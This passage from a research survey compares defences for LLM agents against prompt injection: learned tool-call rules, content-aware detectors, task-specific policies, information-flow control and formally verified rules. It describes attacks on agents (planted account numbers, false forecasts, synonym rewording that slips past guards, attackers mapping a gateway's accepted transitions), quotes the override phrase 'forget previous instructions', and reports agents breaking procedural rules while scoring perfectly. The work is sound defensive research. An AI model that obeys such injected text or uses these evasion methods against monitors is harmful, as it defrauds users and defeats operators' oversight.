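The guards might therefore let through almost a quarter of such payloads. They rejected all 14, so no payload in this test was inside the full specification. The test measures how rarely a payload fits the order rules by accident. That should be rare, because by Dang's count the automaton permits only 142 paths, about 0.02% of the possible five-call sequences of the agent's 15 tools. This rarity does not stop an attacker who deliberately aims for one of those paths.

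### How much does it help to read the arguments?

Order rules use only the tools' names. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, from May 2026, Sultan Zavrak measured how much worse a detector performs when it ignores the content of the calls.

The detector is a classifier trained on both normal and attacked sessions, and it judges each session after it ends. It represents a session as a graph in which each tool call is a node, with links between consecutive calls and between calls that appear to share data. One version receives only metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response, and a number computed from the arguments that does not capture their meaning. Another version receives embeddings of the arguments and responses.

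Zavrak's main dataset, RAS-Eval, has 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from 80 tasks, such as managing files, keeping a calendar and searching the web. In the attacked sessions, an adversary had changed the arguments, the tool responses or, in 82% of cases, both. The table gives the AUROC for one type of classifier:

| Information available | Different tasks in training and testing | Random split |
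|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Content | 0.89 | 0.99 |

With a random split, sessions from the same task can appear in both the training data and the test data. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can memorise which tools went with attacks in this dataset without learning anything general about attacks. This inflated the metadata score by 0.26, enough to make a poor detector look good. The figures for separate tasks are more reliable, even for an agent that performs the same few tasks every day, because the memorised links between tasks and attacks exist only in the dataset.

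How effective order rules appear to be depends heavily on the benchmark. Metadata scored low on RAS-Eval, where the adversary mainly changed the content of the calls. Order rules stopped most attacks in Praetor's tests, but many of those attacks ended in a call to a tool that was missing from the automaton or that came at the wrong point in the sequence.

In one test run, the classifier read the content but still missed most sessions in which only the arguments were false. It detected 21 of these 57 sessions (37%), compared with 82% of those in which only the responses were false and 87% of those in which both were. With 57 sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 50%, but it is clearly lower than the other two. Zavrak suggests that replacing a single file path or identifier changes the embedding too little to stand out from normal variation.

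The normal sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacked sessions came from one, glm-4-flash, so a classifier might detect attacks partly by recognising how that model writes. Zavrak tested whether metadata could reveal the model by training a classifier to pick out glm-4-flash among the normal sessions. Its AUROC was 0.41, worse than guessing, so metadata probably doesn't identify the model.

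No such check exists for the content, because the dataset has too few normal glm-4-flash sessions to repeat the experiment with one model. Zavrak acknowledges that the detector may have used differences in style. That would have raised the content score but not the metadata score, exaggerating the difference the study set out to measure.

Results on a second dataset, ATBench, were weaker. The AUROC with content was 0.76, and the classifier missed 36% of the attacks and flagged 26% of the normal sessions. Zavrak attributes the weaker results to ATBench's shorter sessions and subtler attacks.

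The links between calls added little. On RAS-Eval, a decision-tree method that used only pooled embeddings reached 0.975, higher than any graph-based classifier. The confound also applies to this figure.

### Normal arguments for another purpose

An argument rule can show that £200 is a normal refund, but not that this customer should receive it. Wrong values that look normal are harder to test for than unfamiliar values, because the tester has to know what the user wanted.

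Dang's tests with reworded text come fairly close to this case. An automatic method replaced words in malicious texts with synonyms, and Praetor's guard accepted 18% of the 500 resulting variants. A different embedding model lowered the rate only to 16.5%. The share of attacks that would have achieved their goal may be lower than these acceptance rates.

The guard has this weakness because it has to accept paraphrases by honest users. Synonyms largely preserve meaning, so it also accepts many malicious paraphrases.

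When Praetor instead required every sensitive argument to match a recorded value exactly, the rate fell to 0.4%. This assumes that people have compiled a complete list of sensitive arguments. Dang expects the rate to remain at 18% for sensitive arguments missing from the list.

Dang concludes that the final defense must be exact lists. Rules on the order of calls are not enough, since a simulated attacker who could observe which calls the gateway accepted recovered 88% of the permitted transitions. The guards on text reject most content with an unusual meaning but are vulnerable to rewording. Rewording doesn't help against an exact list, because the comparison makes no allowance for similarity.

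Dang also tested attackers who deliberately tried to satisfy the whole specification, and they rarely succeeded:

| What the attacker had | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 10% of the training traces | 0.0% |
| 50% of the training traces | 0.3% |
| 90% of the training traces | 0.8% |
| 100 accept-or-reject answers from the gateway | 1.2% |

These rates are the best available evidence that the guards can resist a deliberate attacker, though only one using the attack methods tested. Dang's explanation for the figures based on training traces is less convincing. Dang says that an attacker with incomplete data misjudges the centre of the recorded texts by more than the guard's radius for 85% of text arguments. But the radius extends beyond the most distant recorded text, so the average of any selection of those texts must lie inside it, and the low rates need another explanation.

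Exact lists suit arguments whose legitimate values recur, such as file paths, but a list of customers' email addresses would block replies to every new customer. The monitor would also accept an email that sends one listed customer's data to another, because it checks only whether the recipient's address is on the list.

AgentGuardian's patterns are exact too, but they can be very broad. In the file-reading policy that Abaev and colleagues publish, the pattern's third alternative accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces, although the caption suggests that the policy allows only text files in two folders. An injected instruction could therefore have the agent read a confidential text file in another folder, and the path would satisfy the rule as printed.

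Free text is harder for learned rules to check. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that patterns cannot reliably separate harmless text from adversarial instructions, and that filtering out phrases such as "forget previous instructions" does not stop modern attacks. Both malicious requests that AgentGuardian missed were in the IT support application, where users describe problems in their own words. Abaev and colleagues do not explain why these two passed.

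*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks that keep the action the user wanted but change one of its arguments, which the paper calls parameter poisoning. In one example, the agent makes the transfer the user wanted, but to an account number that an attacker planted in something the agent read. The correct number was still in the protected record of payees.

The evaluation used 144 pairs of test cases built from AgentDojo's banking, travel, office and Slack scenarios. Both cases in a pair have the same user task, but only one contains planted information. An attack succeeded if the attacker's value appeared in a tool call that the agent carried out. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 93.1% of cases with Qwen3.6-27B and 57.6% with GPT-4o.

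Two defences that look for tool calls caused by planted content, MELON and AttriGuard, lowered the rate with Qwen only to 79.2% and 73.6%. MELON reruns the task with parts of the input hidden and compares the calls. This works less well when the user's task requires the same call anyway.

Neither defence learns rules from normal traces, and Wang, Ma and colleagues did not test one that does. An exact list of payees would presumably stop a transfer to an unknown account. In another of their examples, the text of a review determines a location that the agent should have taken from elsewhere. A list would not help there, because many different places are legitimate values for that argument.

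### A false answer after ordinary calls

An agent's final answer to its user is usually not a tool call, so a gateway between the agent and its services never receives it. If the email assistant from Dziemian and colleagues had left the deadline notice out of its report but not marked it as read, the user could still have missed the deadline, and the trace would have contained no harmful call.

The clinic agent could do harm in the same way. It retrieves a checklist of steps to prepare for a visit and passes them on to the patient. If an injected instruction caused the agent to leave one step out of its answer, the trace would still show the correct symptom, the correct department and the original checklist. A run without the injection could produce exactly the same trace, so no rule about tool calls could distinguish the two.

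Researchers have for some time studied attacks on what models write. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 papers on prompt injection attacks. Six describe attempts to change the score a model gives as a reviewer or evaluator, one is about medical misinformation, and another is about the ranking of search results. Most of these papers are about models with a narrow function rather than agents with many tools, but an agent that writes reports or recommendations is exposed to the same kind of manipulation.

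A monitor that reads tool responses may find evidence of a false answer if a false response caused it. On RAS-Eval, Zavrak's classifier detected 82% of the sessions in which only responses had changed. Praetor's traces contain no responses, so the same sessions could look entirely normal in its traces. If the tool response is correct but the agent misreports it, the monitor can detect the error only if it also reads the answer.

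### Why agents may widen the gap

Attacks within a specification were already possible against Unix programs, but agents have two properties that may make them easier.

LLM agents take instructions from data. A conventional program's code determines how each input can affect its system calls, and an attacker usually needs to exploit a flaw to change those effects. *SPA* (2026) notes that in an agent, instructions and data share the same natural-language channel. Wang, Li and colleagues add that markers separate the operator's instructions, the user's request and the tool responses, but the model still processes them all as one sequence. Text from an untrusted web page can therefore influence a tool call even when the software has no flaw.

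Feng's monitor could detect certain attacks from the program's call stack even when the system calls looked normal. But an agent that follows an injected instruction runs its software as usual, so the call stack may look normal too.

An attacker does not always need to give an instruction. *SPA* points out that an agent can perform exactly the sequence of actions its user intended and still transfer money to an attacker's bank account. In such a case, a filter that searches the input for commands may find none.

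Sometimes the user wants the agent to follow instructions it reads, such as the setup instructions in a software project. Wang, Li and colleagues call tasks *context-dependent* if the next action depends on what the agent finds along the way. They judge that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed cannot support such tasks. A learned specification can support them, because the resulting calls are in the record it was learned from. But it also permits the same calls when the instructions come from an attacker.

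A user might ask an agent to move an event indoors if the forecast predicts rain. If an attacker plants a false forecast of rain, the agent moves the event. The agent has followed the request, moving the event and leaving it in place are both normal outcomes, and the trace may be identical to one produced by a genuine forecast.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested attacks of this kind with a new benchmark, AgentPI, and the model GPT-4o-mini. It covers five types of attack:

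| What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The tool | The agent makes a transfer instead of checking a balance |
| An argument | The agent extracts a fraudulent account number from a document |
| A condition | A false weather report leads the agent to take the wrong branch |
| A calculation | The agent picks the largest value instead of the smallest |
| Delegated instructions | A file that the user told the agent to follow contains a harmful command |

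Two defences that check an agent's actions, Progent and MELON, almost eliminated the attacks that changed the tool or misused delegated instructions. They helped little against false arguments, conditions and calculations. With Progent, which restricts tool calls through explicit policies, the agent also completed fewer than 30% of its tasks when there was no attack. These defences don't learn from traces, so the results don't directly measure learned rules, but they do show that an attack can succeed without making the agent do anything a check of its actions would forbid.

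The other property is that the right action depends on the user's request. Most of the privileged Unix programs for which Ko wrote specifications had one fixed job, but even a narrow agent receives a different request each time. For a request u, let I(u) be the set of traces that properly carry it out. If the monitor can't see the request, the narrowest specification that never blocks legitimate work is

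P = I(u₁) ∪ I(u₂) ∪ I(u₃) ∪ …

with one set for every request that the agent may receive. While the agent works on u₁, a trace that belongs only to I(u₂) is wrong but still inside P. A refund of £200 is correct for one customer and a loss to the company for another. Even a perfect learner with unlimited clean data would have this gap.

Some Unix programs posed the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The data-flow rules of Bhatkar, Chaturvedi and Sekar handled it for `tar` because the user named the directory on the command line, where the monitor could read it. A request to an agent, however, is in ordinary language and is usually missing from the tool-call trace.

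Wang, Ma and colleagues describe the dependence on the request more precisely. For a user's task T, a source r and a fact f that helps to determine an argument, they define

A_T(r, f) = 1 if r may determine f in this task, and 0 otherwise.

Here T is the task, not the trace of a run. Because A depends on T, the same source can be acceptable for one task and not for another. For example, an email is allowed to determine the amount of a payment if the user asks the agent to pay the amount stated in it, but not if the user asks for a summary of the email and a payment of £50.

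Their experiments support the definition. When they removed this dependence on the task from their own defence, the agent completed 59.7% of harmless tasks instead of 82.6%, while attack success hardly changed. Fixed levels of trust blocked many values that the user's request had made legitimate.

### Do the benchmarks contain such attacks?

Whether an attack stays within a specification depends on both the attack and the specification, so a benchmark alone cannot determine which attacks qualify. Evaluators have to learn rules from normal runs and then check which attacks those rules permit. The monitor accepts all of these attacks by definition, so the useful measure is how often attackers can achieve their goals while following the rules.

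Wang, Li and colleagues examined five widely used benchmarks: AgentDojo, Agent Security Bench, InjecAgent, BIPIA and OpenPI. All five rely on template attacks, which do not adapt to the agent's task or to what the agent finds while working. None includes attacks designed for context-dependent tasks. A template attack can fit a learned specification only by chance.

Some benchmarks count success in ways poorly suited to detecting a false answer that leaves the environment unchanged. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench mainly check the state of the simulated environment after a run, and InjecAgent checks which function the agent called. BIPIA and OpenPI examine what a model writes, but they were designed for language models in general and contain no tool-call sequences from which to learn rules.

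The tests of learned rules and the newer collections of attacks compare as follows:

| Test | What the attacks do | Do any fit learned rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, as used by Dang | Follow templates written without knowledge of the automaton | By chance, including the 2.2% that succeeded in structured workflows |
| Dang's 1,000 payloads | Try to steal data in several steps | None: 14 fitted the order rules, but the guards rejected them |
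| Abnormal traces from Liu and colleagues | Result from altered tasks or tool responses | Some, namely those that TraceAegis missed |
| Malicious requests from Abaev and colleagues | In the published examples, contain malformed values or obvious commands | Two of 20 |
| RAS-Eval | Change arguments, responses or both | Unknown: Zavrak trained a classifier on attacks instead |
| Pairs from Wang, Ma and colleagues | Keep the intended action but change an argument | Unknown: no learned rules in the test |
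| AgentPI | Change tools, arguments, conditions, calculations or delegated instructions | Unknown: no learned rules in the test |

These researchers did not test learned rules on the collections with the most relevant attacks. Even together, Praetor's 2.2% and the 93.1% for parameter poisoning don't show how well learned rules would stop such attacks, because the 2.2% comes from attacks mostly designed without regard to the agent's normal behaviour and the 93.1% comes from an agent without a monitor.

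## Which of these misses do task-specific rules and information-flow control close?

Learned rules accept a £200 refund to the wrong customer because nothing in the trace distinguishes it from a correct one. Monitors can also use information from outside the trace. Some read the user's request, some track where each value came from, and some apply rules that people wrote from knowledge of the agent's job. This information helps them catch some of what learned rules miss, but the agent often completes fewer tasks as a result.

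### Rules for the current request

A monitor without access to the request has to accept every trace that would be proper for some request, which is the union I(u₁) ∪ I(u₂) ∪ … from the previous section. A task-specific policy is meant to permit only I(u), the traces that properly carry out the current request u. It can therefore reject a call that the agent routinely makes if the current task doesn't require it.

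*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents a system of this kind called Conseca. At the start of each task, a language model writes a policy from the user's request, the tools' documentation and other information the developer trusts, such as user names and email addresses. The model never reads the contents of emails or files, so text injected there cannot influence the policy. An ordinary program then checks every call against the policy.

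In one example, a user, Alice, asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The policy lets the agent send an email only if Alice is the sender, the recipient has an address at her company, and the subject contains the word "urgent". It forbids deleting any email. Each rule comes with a written reason, so a person can review it.

Tsai and Bagdasarian planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to a certain employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca let the agent forward them only when the user had asked it to perform the tasks in urgent emails. A learned rule that did not take the user's request into account would have had to allow the forwarding in both cases or block it in both.

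The agent completed an average of 12.0 of 20 tasks with Conseca, compared with 14.0 without a policy and 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. Conseca therefore reduced task completion only modestly, but a single planted email is weak evidence of how well such policies resist attacks in general.

Conseca has trouble when the request leaves the details to the data. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in their manager's email, the policy has to be ready before anyone has read the email. Progent, the system of explicit policies mentioned earlier, updates the policy during the task instead. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, illustrate this with a user who asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says:

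1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email contains a to-do list, which tells the agent to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account. A language model proposes adding the tools for this. Because this expands the agent's permissions, somebody has to approve it.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing posts only to that name, which takes effect automatically because it narrows the permissions.
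4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to send the email, but no rule allows it, so Progent blocks the call. The agent then posts the summary as the user wanted.

The injected text might also deceive the model that updates the policy. Progent therefore has an SMT solver, a program that checks logical conditions, compare the old and new policies. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect without approval only if

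A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but not that the approvals are correct. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a related concern, that adversarial text in a tool's response may lead the update mechanism to relax the policy.

In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On Agent Security Bench, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as before. To simulate a careless user, they had the system approve every expansion automatically, but only 6% of updates were expansions. The first policy, based on the user's request, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5% on its own, so it provided most of the protection.

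The rate fell to zero with a human reviewer. The reviewer rejected every expansion that would add a malicious address, so this result assumes that a reviewer can recognise one.

Many AgentDojo requests state a clear goal, which makes it easier to write a policy in advance. On AgentPI, where the next step depends more on what the agent finds, the agent using Progent failed most of the harmless tasks. How much a task-specific policy interferes with harmless tasks seems to depend heavily on how much the request reveals about the steps needed.

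The 1.0% also excludes two of the most relevant attacks, both from AgentDojo, which trick the agent into choosing a different but legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues removed them, arguing that an attacker who controls the hotel information could falsify it and that even a person couldn't tell the difference. That may be a fair objection to the two tests, but they are clear examples of within-specification attacks, because the user asked for a hotel and any policy that permits the task must permit some booking.

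The £200 refund can pass for the same reason. If a manager asks the agent to refund what the company owes a customer, the request justifies a refund but doesn't specify the amount. Progent also doesn't check the agent's final answer.

### Where each value came from

Suppose an agent emails the same report to the same address in two runs. In one run the user typed the address, and in the other the user left it open and the agent found it on a web page. The calls are identical, so a monitor that reads only the calls must accept both or reject both. If the trace also records where the address came from, the monitor can require recipients to come from the user or the address book.

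Information-flow control applies this idea to all the data an agent handles. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes one such system, CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which uses two language models. The first reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The second extracts values from untrusted content but cannot send instructions to the first. The software that runs the program labels each value with its sources and who may read it.

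Under CaMeL, an injected instruction can falsify a value, such as an account number in a document, but it cannot add a step to the plan. Before each tool call, a rule checks the arguments' labels, which record where their values came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this check with ordinary permissions. An agent that may send email can be tricked into sending sensitive data in a plausible message, but CaMeL can block the message based on where its contents came from.

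*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models such agents mathematically, includes a rule that an email's subject and body must be trusted. If an email passes this rule, no change to untrusted data could have altered its subject or body. That guarantee is much stronger than any learned rule can give, but the rule would also stop an agent from emailing its user a summary of an untrusted web page.

A simpler design applies the labels to the agent's whole conversation, so once the agent has read something untrusted, everything it does afterwards counts as possibly influenced by it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) presents Fides, which tries to keep this from blocking too many later calls. If a tool's response would make the conversation less trusted or more secret, Fides stores the response in a variable, which the agent can pass to another tool without reading the contents.

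Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a policy monitor called FORGE. It records which messages and tool responses may have influenced each action, and derives labels from this record. One rule blocks an action a under three conditions:

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) ∧ Tainted(a) ∧ HasSecret(a)

Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. An instruction injected into the document leads the agent to read a confidential file and try to email its contents to an outsider. FORGE blocks the email because it depends on both the supplier's document, which taints it, and the confidential file. FORGE would allow an email to the same outsider that depended only on public documents.

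Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare the Fides policy with their own on AgentDojo, with an agent running on GPT-4o. Their comparison also included a simple filter for which a language model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request. In all the runs in the table, the agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool responses, which itself reduces attacks:

| Policy | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that took effect |
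|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Fides labels | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE's own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

With the Fides policy, the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without it, because the policy blocks any consequential call once the agent has read untrusted text. However, the test used AgentDojo's standard agent, apparently without Fides's variables, so the complete system might do better.

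FORGE's own policy checks where individual arguments came from, so the agent can still email an address from the user's request after reading a web page. The policy stopped almost all the attacks that the tool filter missed, but when there was no attack, the agent's task completion rate was about 11 percentage points lower. That loss is easier to justify for an agent that can move money than for one that books meeting rooms, because an attack could do more damage.

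The origin of the data is sometimes not enough to tell a correct tool call from a wrong one. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the correct file name and every wrong one come from the same listing. FORGE's policy therefore computes which file is the largest and allows the agent to delete only that one. The user's request supplies the criterion, so this rule depends on the request as well as the origin of the data.

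Origin rules miss attacks that take effect in the agent's final answer, which involves no tool call. In the runs shown in the table, 12 of 4,745 attacks succeeded against the Fides policy and 10 of 4,745 against FORGE's own policy. All of them made the agent recommend an attacker's hotel in its final answer.

When Palumbo and colleagues ran their own policy without repeating the user's request, the agent also booked the most expensive hotel in Paris three times, as an attacker wanted. The user had asked for a hotel on the same dates within a price limit. The hotel was in a trusted catalogue and the policy had no rule about prices, so the booking broke none of its rules. Shi and colleagues left out attacks much like these.

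Origin rules also fail when the user has told the agent to rely on a source that the attacker controls. The attacker can then use a fraudulent invoice to set the amount of a payment, or a false weather forecast to move an event indoors, without causing any forbidden flow.

Sequeira and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, combine origin with learning. Their system records where each argument came from in earlier legitimate runs, and whether the agent copied, derived or invented it. A new call then goes through up to three checks:

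- A classifier compares the order of calls and the origins of the arguments with the record, and allows the call, blocks it or leaves it undecided.
- An undecided call passes if its sensitive arguments have known values from trusted sources.
- If it doesn't pass, a language model compares the call with the user's request.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one of the emails leads the agent to try to forward messages to a new address. If the classifier leaves the call undecided, the second check cannot clear it, because the address is unknown and came from an untrusted email. The third check should reject it, since the user asked only for a summary.

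On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of harmless runs. Stopping the other 5% would still interrupt a busy agent often. The agent itself reports where its arguments came from, and it may report this wrongly under an attacker's influence. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these reports aren't fully trustworthy on their own. They also exclude false answers and ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

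### Rules written from the agent's purpose

Ko based his specifications on the purpose of a Unix program, and several recent systems take the same approach to agents. Their rules describe what the operator wants, so unusual but legitimate behaviour need not cause an alarm, and repeating a mistake doesn't make it acceptable.

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to the user's son, Bob. Before any transfer, the rule requires the agent to ask the user if the recipient isn't a verified family member. The transfer to the son goes through, while one to a new colleague also called Bob would need confirmation. The rule needs no record of earlier transfers, but it would accept an injected transfer of any amount to the son.

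AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions in tests with coding agents. The language model o1 wrote rules for agents that control robots. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazardous actions.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use temporal logic, which expresses how events must follow one another. For example, the formula

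G(search → F cite)

requires that every search is eventually followed by a citation. G means "at every point" and F means "at some later point". A monitor can't reject a run for breaking this rule until the run has ended, because the citation might still come. AgentLTL checks such rules afterwards and enforces only those that a call can definitely break, much as Schneider's theorem would suggest.

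In tests of seven models on artificial procedures with up to 50 tool calls, blocking a forbidden call with a warning improved compliance for five models and slightly worsened it for two strong ones. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst option for four of the seven, because it gave the agent no chance to recover. The gentler method, blocking with a warning, lets a call through if the agent repeats it unchanged. Agents rarely did this in the tests, but the tests included no attacks, and an injected instruction could make an agent repeat the blocked call.

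AgentLTL can also check final answers, which most monitors of tool calls ignore. One rule requires every file name, identifier and number in an answer to have appeared in a tool's response. This can catch invented details, but it would not catch the clinic agent leaving a step out of a patient's checklist, or the travel agent recommending an attacker's hotel that was named in the search results.

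### What a proof about a rule covers

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, write rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. In their main example, a shop's agent handles an exchange of goods. Text injected into a tool's response leads the agent to try to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. The text also claims that the customer has already agreed. LeanGuard blocks the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the shop's own records contain no confirmation. The agent then asks the customer, who confirms on a trusted screen, and LeanGuard accepts a corrected call.

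LeanGuard allows a call in context c only if

(at least one permit holds in c) ∧ (every requirement holds in c) ∧ (no prohibition applies in c) ∧ (no check fails with an error)

The context includes the call, trusted facts about the customer and order, and the session history. Sankar and colleagues proved that every call the program allows satisfies the mathematical meaning of the written rules. A bug in the code that evaluates the rules therefore can't let a forbidden call through.

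The theorem holds for every policy, even one that permits every transfer. Its proof depends on the shop's records being accurate and on every important call passing through the monitor. The proof covers whether the record contains a confirmation, but not whether the customer gave it. In the experiments, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations.

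Sankar's group tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. Agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without LeanGuard and none with it, as its design guarantees. A language model also judged the runs against the benchmark's full written policy, and found violations in 6.5% of runs with LeanGuard, compared with 9.7% without it. Some of the violations it reported in the LeanGuard runs were the judge's mistakes, but others concerned requirements that the Lean rules didn't contain.

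Task completion on τ²-bench changed little, from 72.7% to 70.9%, when LeanGuard explained why it had blocked a call. On DTap, a benchmark for prompt injection, the cost was far higher:

| Outcome on DTap | Without LeanGuard | With LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injections that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect prompt injections that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

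The DTap policy let agents read data but not change anything, so part of the protection came from blocking actions such as booking a trip or placing a trade. In the telecom tasks, which rarely required changes, LeanGuard lowered the success rate of direct injections from 55.1% to 2.4% without affecting harmless tasks.

Attacks that do harm through the agent's text still succeeded in 30.2% of the customer-service and travel runs with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0% without it.

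Written rules can also help an agent complete its tasks. When Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce the written airline policy in τ²-bench, task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. A blocked call comes with an explanation, so the agent can correct a mistake before it takes effect.

The difficulty is getting the rules right. Palumbo's group also had a language model translate the airline's policy into formal rules five times. All five translations agreed with a language-model judge on every decision that came up during development. But in 15 trials on new tasks, the success rate ranged from 67% to 100% depending on the translation, while handwritten rules achieved 100%.

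Most of the failures occurred because the translated rules required an accepted reason for every cancellation, whereas the airline required one only when the customer's right to cancel depended on travel insurance. Proving that the rules were enforced correctly would not have exposed this mistake. The recorded decisions did not expose it either, because they included no case in which the translated rules and the airline's policy gave different results. Learned rules have much the same problem.

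### Rules taken from the agent's instructions

AgentPex extracts its rules from the agent's instructions, which avoids some of the work of writing them. In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn tested it on 424 traces from τ²-bench, produced by three models that newer ones have since replaced. Language models judge each finished trace against the extracted rules. Judging a trace takes more than two minutes and costs about two cents, so AgentPex is better suited to later review than to blocking tool calls as they happen.

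In one trace, a customer asks an airline's agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings. The agent cancels the right two, so it gets full marks on the benchmark. But *Willful Disobedience* reports that the agent breaks its instructions by writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. It also never checks that the cancellations went through.

Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect result, 48 (83%) broke at least one procedural rule. However, about 60% of all the model's violations were messages that combined text with a tool call, which would rarely harm a customer. In seven instances, o4-mini committed a more serious violation by changing a customer's account without first confirming who the customer was.

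A learner could easily have treated both kinds of behaviour as normal. Claude combined text and tool calls in 128 of its 140 traces, so this would look like standard practice in a record of its behaviour. The instructions forbid it however often it occurs, which shows the clearest advantage of basing rules on stated intent.

AgentPex can extract only the rules that the instructions contain. If the instructions permit refunds of up to £200 without stating whom the agent may pay, AgentPex has no rule against paying the wrong customer. It also sometimes extracts rules imperfectly; in a small manual check, nine of ten sampled rules fully matched the instructions and one lacked a condition. The tests included no deliberate attacks.

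### The case for learning from traces

One advantage of learned rules is that a gateway can learn them from tool calls alone, without access to the agent's internals, so an operator can use a monitor such as Praetor with an agent bought from another company. By contrast, CaMeL requires a different agent architecture, as Shi and colleagues point out, and FORGE has to record which messages went into each call to the language model.

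This argument is weaker against Progent because Progent can also run as a separate program between an agent and its model and tools. Agent-Sentry itself loses part of the advantage because it adds instructions to the agent's system prompt and extra fields to its tool definitions to determine where arguments came from.

Second, an action can be abnormal without violating any confidentiality rule. Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise their own drafts, and the agent then deletes the drafts by mistake. The drafts are trusted and no secret has left the mailbox, so a rule against leaks would not block the deletion. A rule learned from the order of actions in recorded runs would block it if none of those runs contained a deletion after a summary. A task-specific policy might block it too, but a person or a model has to write that policy for every request.

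Sequeira and colleagues point out that defenses of this kind generally take effort. Progent needs suitable policies for each task, Fides needs labels for its data, and CaMeL has to plan before it knows what the data contain. They cite a result in which CaMeL completed 0% of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. LeanGuard's three customer-service policies cover 43 tools and took 583 lines of Lean, which a language model drafted and people had to review and correct. Learned rules can take much less work to obtain, provided the operator has clean traces.

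These defenses work best on unusual call sequences and familiar tasks. They help much less when a normal call serves the wrong purpose. Agent-Sentry's design reflects this limit by reading what the user asked for when the learned patterns and known values cannot separate a new legitimate request from a careful injection.
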